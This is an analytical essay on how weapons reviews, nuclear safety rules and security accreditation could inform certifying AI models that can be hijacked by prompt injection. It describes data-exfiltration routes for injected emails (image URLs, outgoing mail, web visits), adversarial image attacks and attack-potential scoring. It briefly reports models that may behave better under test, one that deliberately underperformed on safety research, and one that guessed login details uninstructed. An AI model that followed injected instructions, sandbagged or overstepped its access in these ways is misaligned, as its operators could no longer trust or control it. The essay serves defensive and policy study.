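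Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, accepts that reviewers of AI weapons should judge normal use and not every possible misuse, but still expects them to consider attacks on the system. An enemy might hack a weapon and reprogram it to attack civilians, or change the appearance of a school bus so that the weapon mistakes it for a military vehicle. The second attack requires no access to the weapon. Buchan holds that technical experts must satisfy the reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts can't, the reviewers may have to limit the weapon to defence or to stable environments, or require direct human control at all times. If no such limit is adequate, they may have to reject the weapon.

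Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, also think that such attacks change the debate over human control of autonomous weapons. They write that, until recently, hardly anybody took seriously the possibility that someone would deliberately exploit an AI system's weaknesses. Their title refers to an experiment in which an image classifier labelled a picture of a school bus an ostrich after researchers altered the picture too slightly for a person to notice.

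A defender of the narrower reading, which is based on the commentary by Sandoz and colleagues, could reply that enemies have always deceived soldiers. A human gunner might also fire on a bus that an enemy had disguised, but this does not make the gun unlawful, and the enemy is largely to blame. This is a good reason not to reject a weapon merely because somebody could deceive it, but it is less convincing if a known trick works nearly every time. Under Lawand's guide, reviewers should consider a weapon's foreseeable effects, which would then include attacks on buses. In the extreme case, the enemy would decide where the weapon fired, and commanders could not direct it at a military target any better than a hopelessly inaccurate rocket. So the ease of subversion should matter, even under a rule that ignores remote possibilities.

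Scholars also disagree about when a state has to repeat the review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service, and Buchan cites Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders among those who support continuous review. But Buchan would require a new review only after a material change to the weapon or a change in the state's legal obligations. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require a new review, but modifying defensive software so that it could attack enemy networks would. A newly invented attack changes neither the weapon nor the law, so it might not trigger a review under this rule. That seems too lax for AI systems, because Claude Opus 5's resistance collapsed when Gray Swan improved the attacker, without any change to the model.

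Two other features of legal review would be useful in a certificate for AI. First, reviewers can approve a weapon under stated conditions. In one of Buchan's examples, an armed autonomous vehicle distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. Reviewers can approve the vehicle and tell commanders about these limits. Second, a state that buys a weapon must do its own review and may not rely on assurances from the manufacturer or another government. Similarly, the firm would be wise not to rely on the salesman's claims about the invoice assistant.

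In practice, though, the review system is weak. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. Governments usually keep the results secret. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

### Subversion as a failure

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

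Under the directive, a weapon fails if it cannot perform as its designers intended. The possible causes listed include human error, coding errors, malfunctions, enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming (drowning out a signal), spoofing (imitating one) and decoys. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the original 2012 directive had the same list, so the Pentagon counted enemy interference as a cause of failure long before language models became widespread. A missile that hits a hospital because an enemy sent it a false signal has failed, just as it would have if a programmer had made a mistake.

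The directive is mainly meant to prevent "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This definition depends on what the weapon's principals want, much as definitions of alignment do. But it concerns only what happens, so officials do not have to decide what the weapon was "trying" to do. By the same standard, the invoice assistant would fail whether it was misled by a lie or followed a hidden command, because the firm did not intend to pay the stranger.

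The directive requires weapons to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", not to resist every possible attack. Testers therefore can't rely only on a fixed list of old attacks, but they need not consider an enemy with unlimited powers. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still letting the weapon do its job. A weapon that never fires would fail this standard, just as an assistant that refuses every invoice would fail Li and Zhao's test of competence.

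Several other rules deal with what happens when resistance fails:

- If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commanders intended, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.
- Engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour.
- After the weapon enters service, its owners must watch for changes in its surroundings, inputs or use that could cause failures.
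- A modified version needs a new senior review if the countermeasures expected from an enemy differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval.

The last rule partly fills the gap in Buchan's account of legal review, because it makes the enemy's methods part of what officials approved. But the rule applies to modified weapons, so monitoring would have to detect a new attack on an unchanged weapon.

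Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. They check, among other things, that testing has covered possible enemy actions. The worse the consequences of an unintended engagement or outside interference, the more demanding the testing must be. A similar rule for AI would require much stronger evidence about an assistant that can transfer millions of dollars than about one that can pay 5,000 dollars at a time.

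The senior review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons or some defensive systems that an operator supervises, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy alone. Doctrine restrains the soldiers who use such a weapon, but not an enemy who gains control of it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly officials apply the rules, because the Pentagon has repeatedly declined to reveal which weapons have gone through the process, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported.

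These rules may also be changing. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell in early September, so some details of the 2023 text may no longer apply. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with new attacks, but the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI.

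Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that revising the rules rapidly could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what would limit the danger if the new rules shortened testing. Senator Gallego's office (2026) published further questions, including whether the Pentagon had assessed attempts by adversaries to cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons so that the United States would lose bases and overflight rights abroad. One attack by such a weapon on an ally might be enough, so the adversary would not need to defeat the weapon in battle.

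### What testers found

The best-known public evidence on how well American weapons resist attack predates the current directive. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results of the Pentagon's own tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers found weaknesses that could endanger the mission of nearly every weapon they tested during development.

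Many of the attacks were simple. In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Testers often worked unnoticed. Known problems were also difficult to fix, and one later test showed that engineers had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment.

Officials in charge of the weapons told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed test results as unrealistic. Anthropic makes a similar objection to Gray Swan's stronger attacks on Claude, though it published the results anyway. The objection is sometimes fair, because testers may start with access that a real enemy would have to gain first. But GAO thought the tests were more likely to understate the problem, because they were short and limited in scope, while a hostile state can spend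 years preparing an attack.

Nearly all of these weapons were conventional military systems with weaknesses in things like passwords and unencrypted communications, so the results do not show how often an enemy could spoof an AI system. They do show that a requirement to resist attack means little unless somebody tests whether the weapon meets it and can insist on repairs. A weapon with known weaknesses can still enter service if an official grants it an authorisation to operate.

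In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that the Pentagon was doing more cyber testing and had better access to experts. But three of the five weapons contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. A contractor could therefore meet such a contract and still deliver a weapon that was easy to attack. Similarly, the firm could receive an invoice assistant that was easy to hijack if its contract promised an "aligned" model and did not mention hostile email.

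The directive relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing to set realistic standards and judge whether weapons meet them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave this office with 46 staff, about half its previous number. The cuts did not change the rules on adaptive adversaries, but they left fewer people to check compliance.

### One in a billion

Nuclear weapons have much more exact safety standards. The Walske criteria, which the defence official Carl Walske set out in 1968, limit the probability that a faulty component will detonate an American warhead before it receives the signal to prepare for use. Separate rules cover deliberate detonation by someone without authority.

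| Possible cause of a detonation | Limit | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| A component fails during normal storage or operation | One in a billion over the warhead's lifetime | Safety devices inside the warhead |
| A component fails in an accident, such as a fire or plane crash | One in a million per accident | The same devices, designed to survive the accident or fail safely |
| Somebody deliberately tries to set the warhead off without authority | No numerical limit in the criteria | Codes, guards and rules on who may have access |

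Nobody can test a billion warheads, so engineers have to combine evidence about separate barriers. If a warhead has three barriers that fail independently, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the probability that all three fail is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. As with the firm's two invoice checks, this works only if the barriers really are independent.

One kind of barrier is a switch that closes only when it receives a particular long pattern of pulses. A fire or lightning strike is extremely unlikely to produce the pattern, so the switch gives strong protection against accidents. But somebody who knew the pattern and could reach the wiring could send it. The probability of an accidental match would not matter to that person, just as the invoice assistant's ordinary error rate does not matter to a fraudster who has found an email that works.

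The Walske criteria measure the reliability of a warhead's components on the assumption that the warhead receives only the signals specified for it, such as monitoring signals. A separate American safety standard requires "positive measures" against deliberate unauthorized arming or launching, but attaches no probability to them.

These measures are known as use controls. A permissive action link, for example, is a lock inside the weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. Some versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes, which stops an attacker from trying every possibility. A separate rule requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, so that one disloyal person cannot act alone.

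Engineers treat malfunctions and deliberate attacks as separate problems because each needs different evidence. They can estimate how often a component fails in a fire by burning many copies of it, but they can't estimate to one part in a billion how often an officer will betray their country, or predict what a future enemy will know. A weapon's use controls therefore limit what any one person can do and prevent anyone from finding the code by repeated guessing.

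The firm could apply the same division to its assistant by measuring how often it makes mistakes on ordinary invoices and relying on the list of approved accounts to stop fraud. Like that list, nuclear use controls depend on people, who have to keep the codes secret, so the controls are not guaranteed to work.

### Language models outside the weapon

The reviews discussed so far depend on officials being able to identify the weapon. Armed forces also use AI to analyse intelligence and suggest targets, and an enemy might be able to subvert such a system without tampering with any weapon. Buchan gives the example of Lavender, which Israel used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets, with people making the final decisions. If such a system read intercepted messages, an enemy could send false ones to get the wrong person marked.

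Buchan classes Lavender as a "means of warfare" because it directly affects an army's ability to attack, so Article 36 would require a legal review. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and Directive 3000.09 also excludes systems that are not weapons. A model that only helps planners draw up a list of targets could therefore fall outside both American reviews, even though deceiving it might get people killed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning.

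In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker criticise using foundation models in this way. These are large general-purpose models such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. They argue that policymakers have concentrated on whether such models could help somebody build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and have neglected the models' existing role in surveillance and targeting. Developers train these models on vast amounts of public data, including personal information, and anyone who can publish on the web may be able to plant something in that data. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that militaries may need to keep their systems entirely separate from commercial foundation models.

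In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones that allow higher risks. Engineers in nuclear power and defence have long worked to agreed limits on risk, and Khlaaf and Myers West want foundation models in military systems to meet these older standards.

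This criticism applies directly to certifying a model only as "aligned". A commander could not tell from that word which attacks the model resists, how often it fails or what happens when it does. Current models would also have difficulty meeting the older standards. Claude Fable 5.1's result on Gray Swan's saved attacks, one successful attempt in a thousand, is excellent, but few engineers would accept that failure rate in a component that an enemy could attack repeatedly and that could kill people when it failed.

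Separating military models from commercial ones would not be enough to prevent hijacking. Pentagon testers broke into weapons that contractors had built specifically for the military. A purpose-built model with secret training data would be harder for an enemy to study or poison, but it would still have to read reports and messages that the enemy could influence.

American policy is moving in the opposite direction. The White House memorandum tells national security agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI, and to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff without delay. But it requires the technology to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term separately. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, and steerability as the ability to shape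 a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives.

These definitions separate two things that the word "aligned" can conflate, but they do not specify whose objectives count, so a system that anyone could steer would count as highly steerable. The memorandum addresses part of this problem elsewhere by requiring that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a system without the government's approval. An injected instruction does not modify the model itself, but it arguably degrades the system while the attack lasts.

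### No motives to certify

According to the engineering reviews, officials should not call a system fit for use if a realistic enemy can easily turn it against its owners, whether the cause is a coding error or a false signal. This supports counting vulnerability to hijacking against a claim that the invoice assistant is safe to deploy.

The way weapon reviews treat a subvertible system does not show that a hijackable model is misaligned, because nobody thinks a conventional missile has motives. After an enemy spoofs a missile, investigators ask which signal it followed and how to stop that from happening again. A similar investigation of a language model might find that it made an honest mistake about who was speaking or that it was willing to obey anyone, and these could have different consequences for how the model behaves elsewhere.

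Missile tests are also easier to interpret than tests of language models. A missile cannot recognise a test range and fly more accurately there, so engineers can apply the results to battle if the conditions and the enemy's methods are similar. A language model may recognise a test and behave better during it, so even a test against an adaptive attacker could overstate how well the model behaves in use.

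A weapon review would also be unlikely to detect that a model is deliberately doing poor work. The directive requires testers to look for unexpected behaviour, but to spot this they would have to know how well the system could do if it tried. Without OpenAI's matched tasks, a tester might have concluded that GPT-6 Astra simply found safety research harder.

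## How does security accreditation treat a system with known weaknesses?

Weapons and ordinary government computer systems can enter service with known weaknesses if an official accepts the risk. Security specialists expect every product to have some weaknesses, so they have ways to decide which ones are tolerable. In one approach, evaluators grade a product by how capable an attacker it can withstand. In another, a senior official decides whether a particular organisation may run a particular system.

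### Grading a product by its attackers

Product evaluations often follow the Common Criteria, an international standard also published as ISO/IEC 15408. Agencies from twelve countries, including the NCSC and the US National Security Agency (NSA), contributed to its manual for evaluators, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

The vendor first writes a "security target", which describes the product, its intended setting, the threats it faces and what its security functions must do. The vendor also chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At higher levels, evaluators search harder for weaknesses, and the product must resist stronger attackers.

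| Level | How evaluators look for weaknesses | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | They search public information | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | They also look through the design documents, without a fixed plan | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | They follow up areas of concern in the design and read academic research | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | They search the design evidence methodically, to a plan set in advance | Moderate |
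| AVA_VAN.5 | They also search methodically, but assume a stronger attacker | High |

At every level, evaluators try out attacks on the product. They then rate each successful attack by its "attack potential", which measures how much effort and skill it requires. They give points for five factors and add them up:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and exploit it | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, rising to 19 for more than six months |
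| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if only a few people have it |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 if access is easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if bespoke, 9 for several bespoke kinds |

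The manual includes a worked example about a system that people log in to with a number of four to six digits. Users may not repeat a digit or choose a run such as 7654. In the worst case, everyone chooses only four digits, which allows 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 numbers. Fourteen of these are runs, leaving 5,026, so an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks for an hour after six failures, but it resets its count every five minutes. A patient attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, and will get in after about

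2,513 ÷ 60 ≈ 42 hours

This earns 1 point for time and none for expertise, knowledge or equipment. The manual describes access as easy, which should add another point, although it gives the total as 1. The discrepancy makes no difference to the result, because any successful attack worth less than 10 points is enough to fail a product at every level:

| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential required | Levels the product can still meet |
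|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

In another of the manual's examples, a vendor claims AVA_VAN.5 and evaluators break the product with an attack worth 21 points. The product fails, because at that level it must withstand any attack worth less than 25 points. If the vendor had claimed only AVA_VAN.4, the same product would have passed. The evaluators would have listed the weakness in their technical report as a residual vulnerability, meaning one that an attacker of the assumed strength can't exploit in the intended setting. They must also report how they found each residual vulnerability, which security requirement it affects and how they scored it.

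Evaluators also consider protection outside the product. If guards keep strangers away from a device, evaluators can disregard a weakness that an attacker could exploit only by touching the device. Similarly, if the payment software rejects every account that an employee has not approved, evaluators could decide that a fraudster can't redirect a payment by tricking the invoice assistant.

If the assistant lacked that protection, a fraudster with some knowledge of prompt injection might buy a copy and, within two weeks, find an email that hijacks it, using public information and an ordinary computer. The attack would score 2 points for time and 3 for expertise. Opportunity would add nothing, because the fraudster can email the firm at will. The total would be 5, and the assistant would fail at every level.

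Hijacking a more resistant assistant might require an expert to spend two months building an attack program like Shade. This attack would score 7 points for time, 6 for expertise, 1 for easy access and 4 for specialised equipment, for a total of 18. The assistant could then pass at AVA_VAN.3, with the attack recorded as a residual vulnerability. These scores are illustrative, but a claim that the model resists attacks scoring below 18 would be far more useful to the firm than a claim that it is "robust".

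According to the Common Criteria manual, nobody has proved these numbers mathematically, and evaluators may adjust them for different technologies. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives separate scoring guidance for one kind of hardware. The European standards body ETSI has a specification, not specific to AI, that helps standards writers prepare for AVA_VAN analysis. Evaluators could presumably develop a scoring table for language models in the same way, though they would need to agree on what counts as expertise in persuading a model.

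### A named person who accepts the risk

A certified product can still be a poor choice for a particular organisation. US federal agencies judge whether a system is suitable for them using a process set out in the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agency estimates how much harm the system's failure could do, chooses security controls to match, installs them and has assessors check them. A senior official then decides whether the agency may use the system.

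NIST's *authorizing official* entry defines this official as someone with the authority to "formally assume responsibility" for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. The federal control *CA-6*, as reproduced by CSF Tools, requires an agency to appoint the official, who must authorise the system before it starts operating. Butler and Douglas's guide for software teams describes the authorisation as an explicit acceptance of risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation.

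According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* page on this step, the official bases the decision on documents that include a summary, a security and privacy plan, the assessors' reports, and a "plan of action and milestones". That last plan lists the remaining weaknesses, what the agency will do about them and by when. The official can refuse to authorise the system, or authorise it with conditions or for a limited time. Staff then monitor the system so that the official can reconsider if something changes. NIST calls this "ongoing authorization" in passages of the framework that the software company Rise8 has reproduced. An agency may also rely on another organisation's documents for a system that is already authorised, but it must still choose to accept them.

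At the firm with the invoice assistant, the managing director might play this role. The director could authorise the assistant for six months to pay invoices of up to 5,000 dollars, on condition that payments go only to approved accounts and that someone reviews them every week. If the firm later wanted the same model to draft contracts, the director would need to decide again, because restricting payments to approved accounts would not make contract drafting safer. The director could make both decisions without deciding whether the model was aligned in general.

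One weakness of the process is that officials can accept risks that fall on other people. If a hijacked assistant leaked a supplier's prices, the supplier would suffer for a decision it had no part in. Signing off on a system also doesn't fix it; GAO, for example, found weaknesses in American weapons that had not been corrected.

In September 2025, the US Department of War, the new name for the Department of Defense, announced that it would replace its accreditation process, the Risk Management Framework, with the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department criticised the old framework for relying on static checklists and assessments that captured only a "snapshot in time". The new process has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring starts when a system is deployed, and dashboards are supposed to alert staff to threats as they appear. The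 department wants systems to remain authorised continuously and officials to reuse assessments from one system to another.

Price (2025) argues in *Understanding the DoD's New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* that the new process will succeed only if the department properly applies the idea, from NIST's original guidance, of managing risk at three levels: the whole organisation, each mission and each system.

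Continuous monitoring should suit AI models better than occasional reviews, since attackers can improve at any time. Reusing assessments is riskier, because an assessment of a model that only summarises documents would be of little use to an official deciding whether to approve the same model with access to a payment tool.

### Is prompt injection itself a vulnerability?

Security staff have to list vulnerabilities when they evaluate a product or authorise a system, and they disagree about whether prompt injection belongs on the list. Thacker argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that about 95 per cent of the time it does not. On this view, injection is only a way to deliver an attack, and the vulnerability is whatever the application lets the model do afterwards.

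Thacker gives three examples, all involving an assistant that reads email. In each of them, an attacker's email tells the assistant to include a login code in its summary of the inbox, and the summary then reaches the attacker by a different route:

- The assistant puts the summary into the address of an image, and the user's browser loads the image. This is how EchoLeak worked. The developer can fix it by blocking images from unapproved sites.
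- The assistant emails the summary to the attacker. The developer can require the user to approve every outgoing message.
- The assistant visits a web address that contains the summary. The developer can restrict it to addresses that the user has supplied.

Thacker finds and reports such flaws for money, and complains that companies reject different bugs as duplicates because all the reports mention prompt injection. Thacker therefore has a financial interest in having the bugs counted separately, but the three examples do need different fixes. The injection is nearly the same in each, but a developer who fixed one route would leave the other two open.

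The other 5 per cent are cases where no such fix exists. Thacker imagines an AI system that reads security logs and raises the alarm when it sees a threat. An attacker who can write to the logs could tell it to ignore the attack. The only safeguard outside the model would be a person reading every log, which would make the AI unnecessary. In such cases, Thacker agrees that prompt injection is itself a vulnerability. Developers can only improve the instructions, the filters and the model's alignment training, and accept the remaining risk.

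In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) replies that it always is, even when nobody can remove it. His example is the Pope, who has to walk among crowds and is vulnerable there whether or not anyone has a weapon. The Pope's staff may accept the danger because meeting people is part of his job, but accepting it doesn't remove it. Miessler also points out that SQL injection, which everyone classes as a vulnerability, likewise happens because a system confuses commands with data.

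One could object that being near crowds is part of the Pope's work, and that the real vulnerability is poor screening or a lack of bulletproof glass. Miessler answers that calling the exposure a vulnerability encourages people to look for ways round it, such as a body double. Similarly, engineers may be more likely to look for new designs, perhaps with signed instructions, if they see a model's confusion as a flaw rather than as inherent.

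The two disagree less than their titles suggest. Miessler accepts that someone reporting a bug for a reward should have to show a specific attack and the harm it does. Thacker accepts that injection can cause serious harm and that developers should try to make injection harder. Thacker mainly wants to decide what a developer should repair, while Miessler wants to count everything that adds to a system's risk.

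The Common Criteria can accommodate both positions. A model's susceptibility to injection would be a potential vulnerability wherever the firm used the model. It would be an exploitable vulnerability only where an attacker of the assumed strength could use it to do harm. Fixes like Thacker's would prevent some of that harm, but evaluators would still have to record the remaining weakness, as Miessler wants.

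Thacker's 95 per cent is an estimate, and the true share will probably fall as people rely on models for more decisions. An assistant that decides whether an invoice looks genuine is already somewhat like the log reader, because its harmful output is a wrong judgement. Thacker includes alignment training among the remedies for such cases. Without an outside control, developers have to train the model to treat a stranger's words appropriately, and it is then much harder to say whether they are improving its security or its alignment.

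### What is different about a model

Two features of security accreditation could carry over to AI models without much trouble. Developers could state which attackers a model resists, and the organisation using it could name the person who accepts the remaining risk. That person should not be the one selling the model, who loses nothing if it is tricked into paying a fraudster. But models differ from the products and systems these methods were designed for.

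Common Criteria evaluators must document their attacks so that someone else can repeat them and get an equivalent result. But a language model may pick its words partly at random, so the same email can hijack it on one run and fail on the next. Their manual's basic scoring excludes attacks that depend on unlikely chance events, though evaluators may adjust a rating to account for them.

The login example suggests converting the odds into time, which is a better solution. If an email has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, a fraudster needs a thousand attempts on average. At one a minute, this takes about 17 hours, which earns no points because it is less than a day. A low success rate therefore adds nothing to the score unless something limits the number of attempts, as the terminal's lock does. The calculation is less reliable for a model, because evaluators can count the possible login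 numbers but have to estimate a model's success rate from tests. Some emails may never work, however often the fraudster sends them.

Attacks on models also transfer from one product to another. The Common Criteria allow for attacks that work on every copy of a product, since evaluators consider whether an attacker could write step-by-step instructions for repeating the attack on another copy. But the emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker wrote against Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked on models from OpenAI and Google. An attack rated 18 points when an expert developed it might be rated only 1 or 2 after somebody published the email, because anyone could then copy it in minutes. A developer's rating could therefore fall sharply because of work that somebody did on a competitor's model.

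Each authorising official accepts the risk of one system, so nobody accepts the combined risk that the same email will hijack many organisations' assistants at once.

Prompt injection also lacks a patch. A plan of action and milestones works best when engineers know how to fix a weakness and can set a date. The NCSC doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, and Miessler reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman thought one would require a fundamental advance in computer science. The firm's plan can still include dates for measures outside the model, such as listing the approved accounts by March. The director's only option for the weakness in the model itself is to accept it for a limited period and then review it. People may stop reading an entry that nobody can close. The director could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what would end the authorisation, for example a published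 attack that works on the firm's model more than once in a hundred attempts.

Models change quickly. Evaluators have to check that they are testing the version the vendor described, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 within three months of Fable 5.1, so a six-month evaluation would cover a model that many customers had already stopped using. Even if customers kept the old version, the result would lose value as attackers improved. *IEC 15408*, an encyclopedia-style article, notes that a certificate should be presumed less valid as people discover new attacks. It also says that it is up to the vendor to request and pay for recertification, but a vendor has little reason to pay for a test that could make it lose the certificate.

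Ongoing authorisation copes with change better than a certificate does, but the firm can't easily manage it alone. Although the firm can monitor its own payments, it depends on the developer to tell it when the model has changed and how the new version performs against current attacks.

### Official guidance for AI agents

US agencies have started to adapt their security guidance to AI agents, but none of it yet includes a pass-or-fail test for models. Several of the documents from autumn 2026 use "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write "AI".

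The work closest to the Risk Management Framework is a set of "control overlays". NIST's announcement, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, describes an overlay as a complete set of security controls selected and adjusted for a particular use. NIST has proposed separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents working together. An official deciding about the invoice assistant could use the single-agent overlay as a checklist instead of adapting rules written for databases and web servers.

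*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft written with Apostol Vassilev and three other researchers, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life when they occur. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them. It is open for comments until 18 December. Evaluators could use such a classification to write common threat models for different developers' results. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is part of a series on how to identify agents and decide what they are authorised to do.

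In November, NIST also published findings from a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) bulletin lists remaining work, including clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. Until those responsibilities are settled, the firm would not know whether to call the developer, the salesman or its own bank first.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is the most detailed of these documents on what to do about a misbehaving agent. NIST contributed through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test very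 capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October that federal guidance on securing the closed environments used for such tests is also voluntary.

Much of the agencies' advice is standard security practice. They advise developers to give an agent only the access it needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and be able to stop it quickly. They also tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, and to test controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them.

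NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. According to a footnote, actions resulting from prompt injection therefore count as instructed and are not treated as the primary cause of a control incident.

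By this definition, a payment the assistant made because of a hidden command would not be a control incident, but one it made to a stranger on its own initiative could be. The payment prompted by the lie about the supplier's account is harder to classify. The fraudster gave no order, but the firm had told the assistant to pay invoices, so this payment was arguably instructed too. Claude Mythos 5.1 guessed at login details without being told or encouraged to, which is much closer to what the agencies have in mind.

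This is limited official support for separating hijacking from an agent's own misbehaviour, because the agencies are defining a type of incident and do not discuss whether a hijackable model is aligned. They also group deliberately backdoored models with prompt injection, while Anthropic's April risk update gives a backdoor as an example of misalignment. The agencies' definition depends on whether an adversary directed the action, so it makes no difference whether the adversary changed the model or only sent it an email.

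Investigators may also struggle to tell whether an assistant was hijacked or misbehaved on its own. If it pays a stranger, the payment log will look the same either way. Until somebody finds instructions hidden in an invoice, the firm has to stop the assistant, keep the records and consider both explanations.

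## What should a certificate say about a model that can be hijacked?

Anyone who certifies an AI model has to decide how a successful hijacking should affect the result. A certifier could refuse the certificate, lower a single alignment score, report resistance to hijacking as a separate finding, or certify the model only for a named deployment and against named attackers. The choice matters partly because developers will design their models to meet the certificate's requirements.

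### Refusing after one success

The strictest rule is to refuse the certificate if any hijacking attempt succeeds. This avoids arguments about how low the failure rate should be. Probably no leading model would pass strong tests today. Even Claude Fable 5.1, which set the record on Gray Swan's saved attacks, did not stop all of them. But the certifier's choice of test would decide the result. Fable 5.1 would pass if the certifier used only Anthropic's web-browsing test with both safeguards running, because all 1,100 attempts failed.

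A perfect score also proves less than it seems to. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.2 per cent, or one attempt in 500, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of surviving a whole test depends on how long the test is:

| Attempts in the test | Chance that every attempt fails |
|---|---|
| 100 | 82% |
| 500 | 37% |
| 1,100 | 11% |
| 2,300 | 1% |

A developer would therefore want a short test, or several tries at a long one. If the certifier allowed ten rounds of 1,100 fresh attempts, this model would have about a 69 per cent chance of passing at least one round.

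The rule would also discourage useful work. A developer that cut its model's failure rate from one in ten to one in a thousand would still get no certificate, and a developer that already had a certificate would have a reason not to look for new attacks. The easiest way to pass would be to make a model ignore everything outsiders write, unless the certifier also required the model to complete ordinary tasks.

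In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero. Zero tolerance makes more sense for catastrophic risks, but no test can show that a model will never fail. For those risks, the certifier should therefore ask for controls that work even on a hijacked model.

### One score or two findings

A certifier could instead combine everything into one score. If *A* is a model's score for default behaviour, *R* is its score for resisting hijacking, and *w* is the weight given to default behaviour, then

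score = *w* × *A* + (1 − *w*) × *R*

Which models would pass depends on *w* and the pass mark. A high *w* would favour Claude Opus 5, which did best in Anthropic's behavioural audit, while a low *w* would favour Claude Sonnet 5, which resisted best in the stronger coding test. No weight is correct for every buyer, because a firm that has already restricted its payment tool needs less resistance from the model than one that hasn't.

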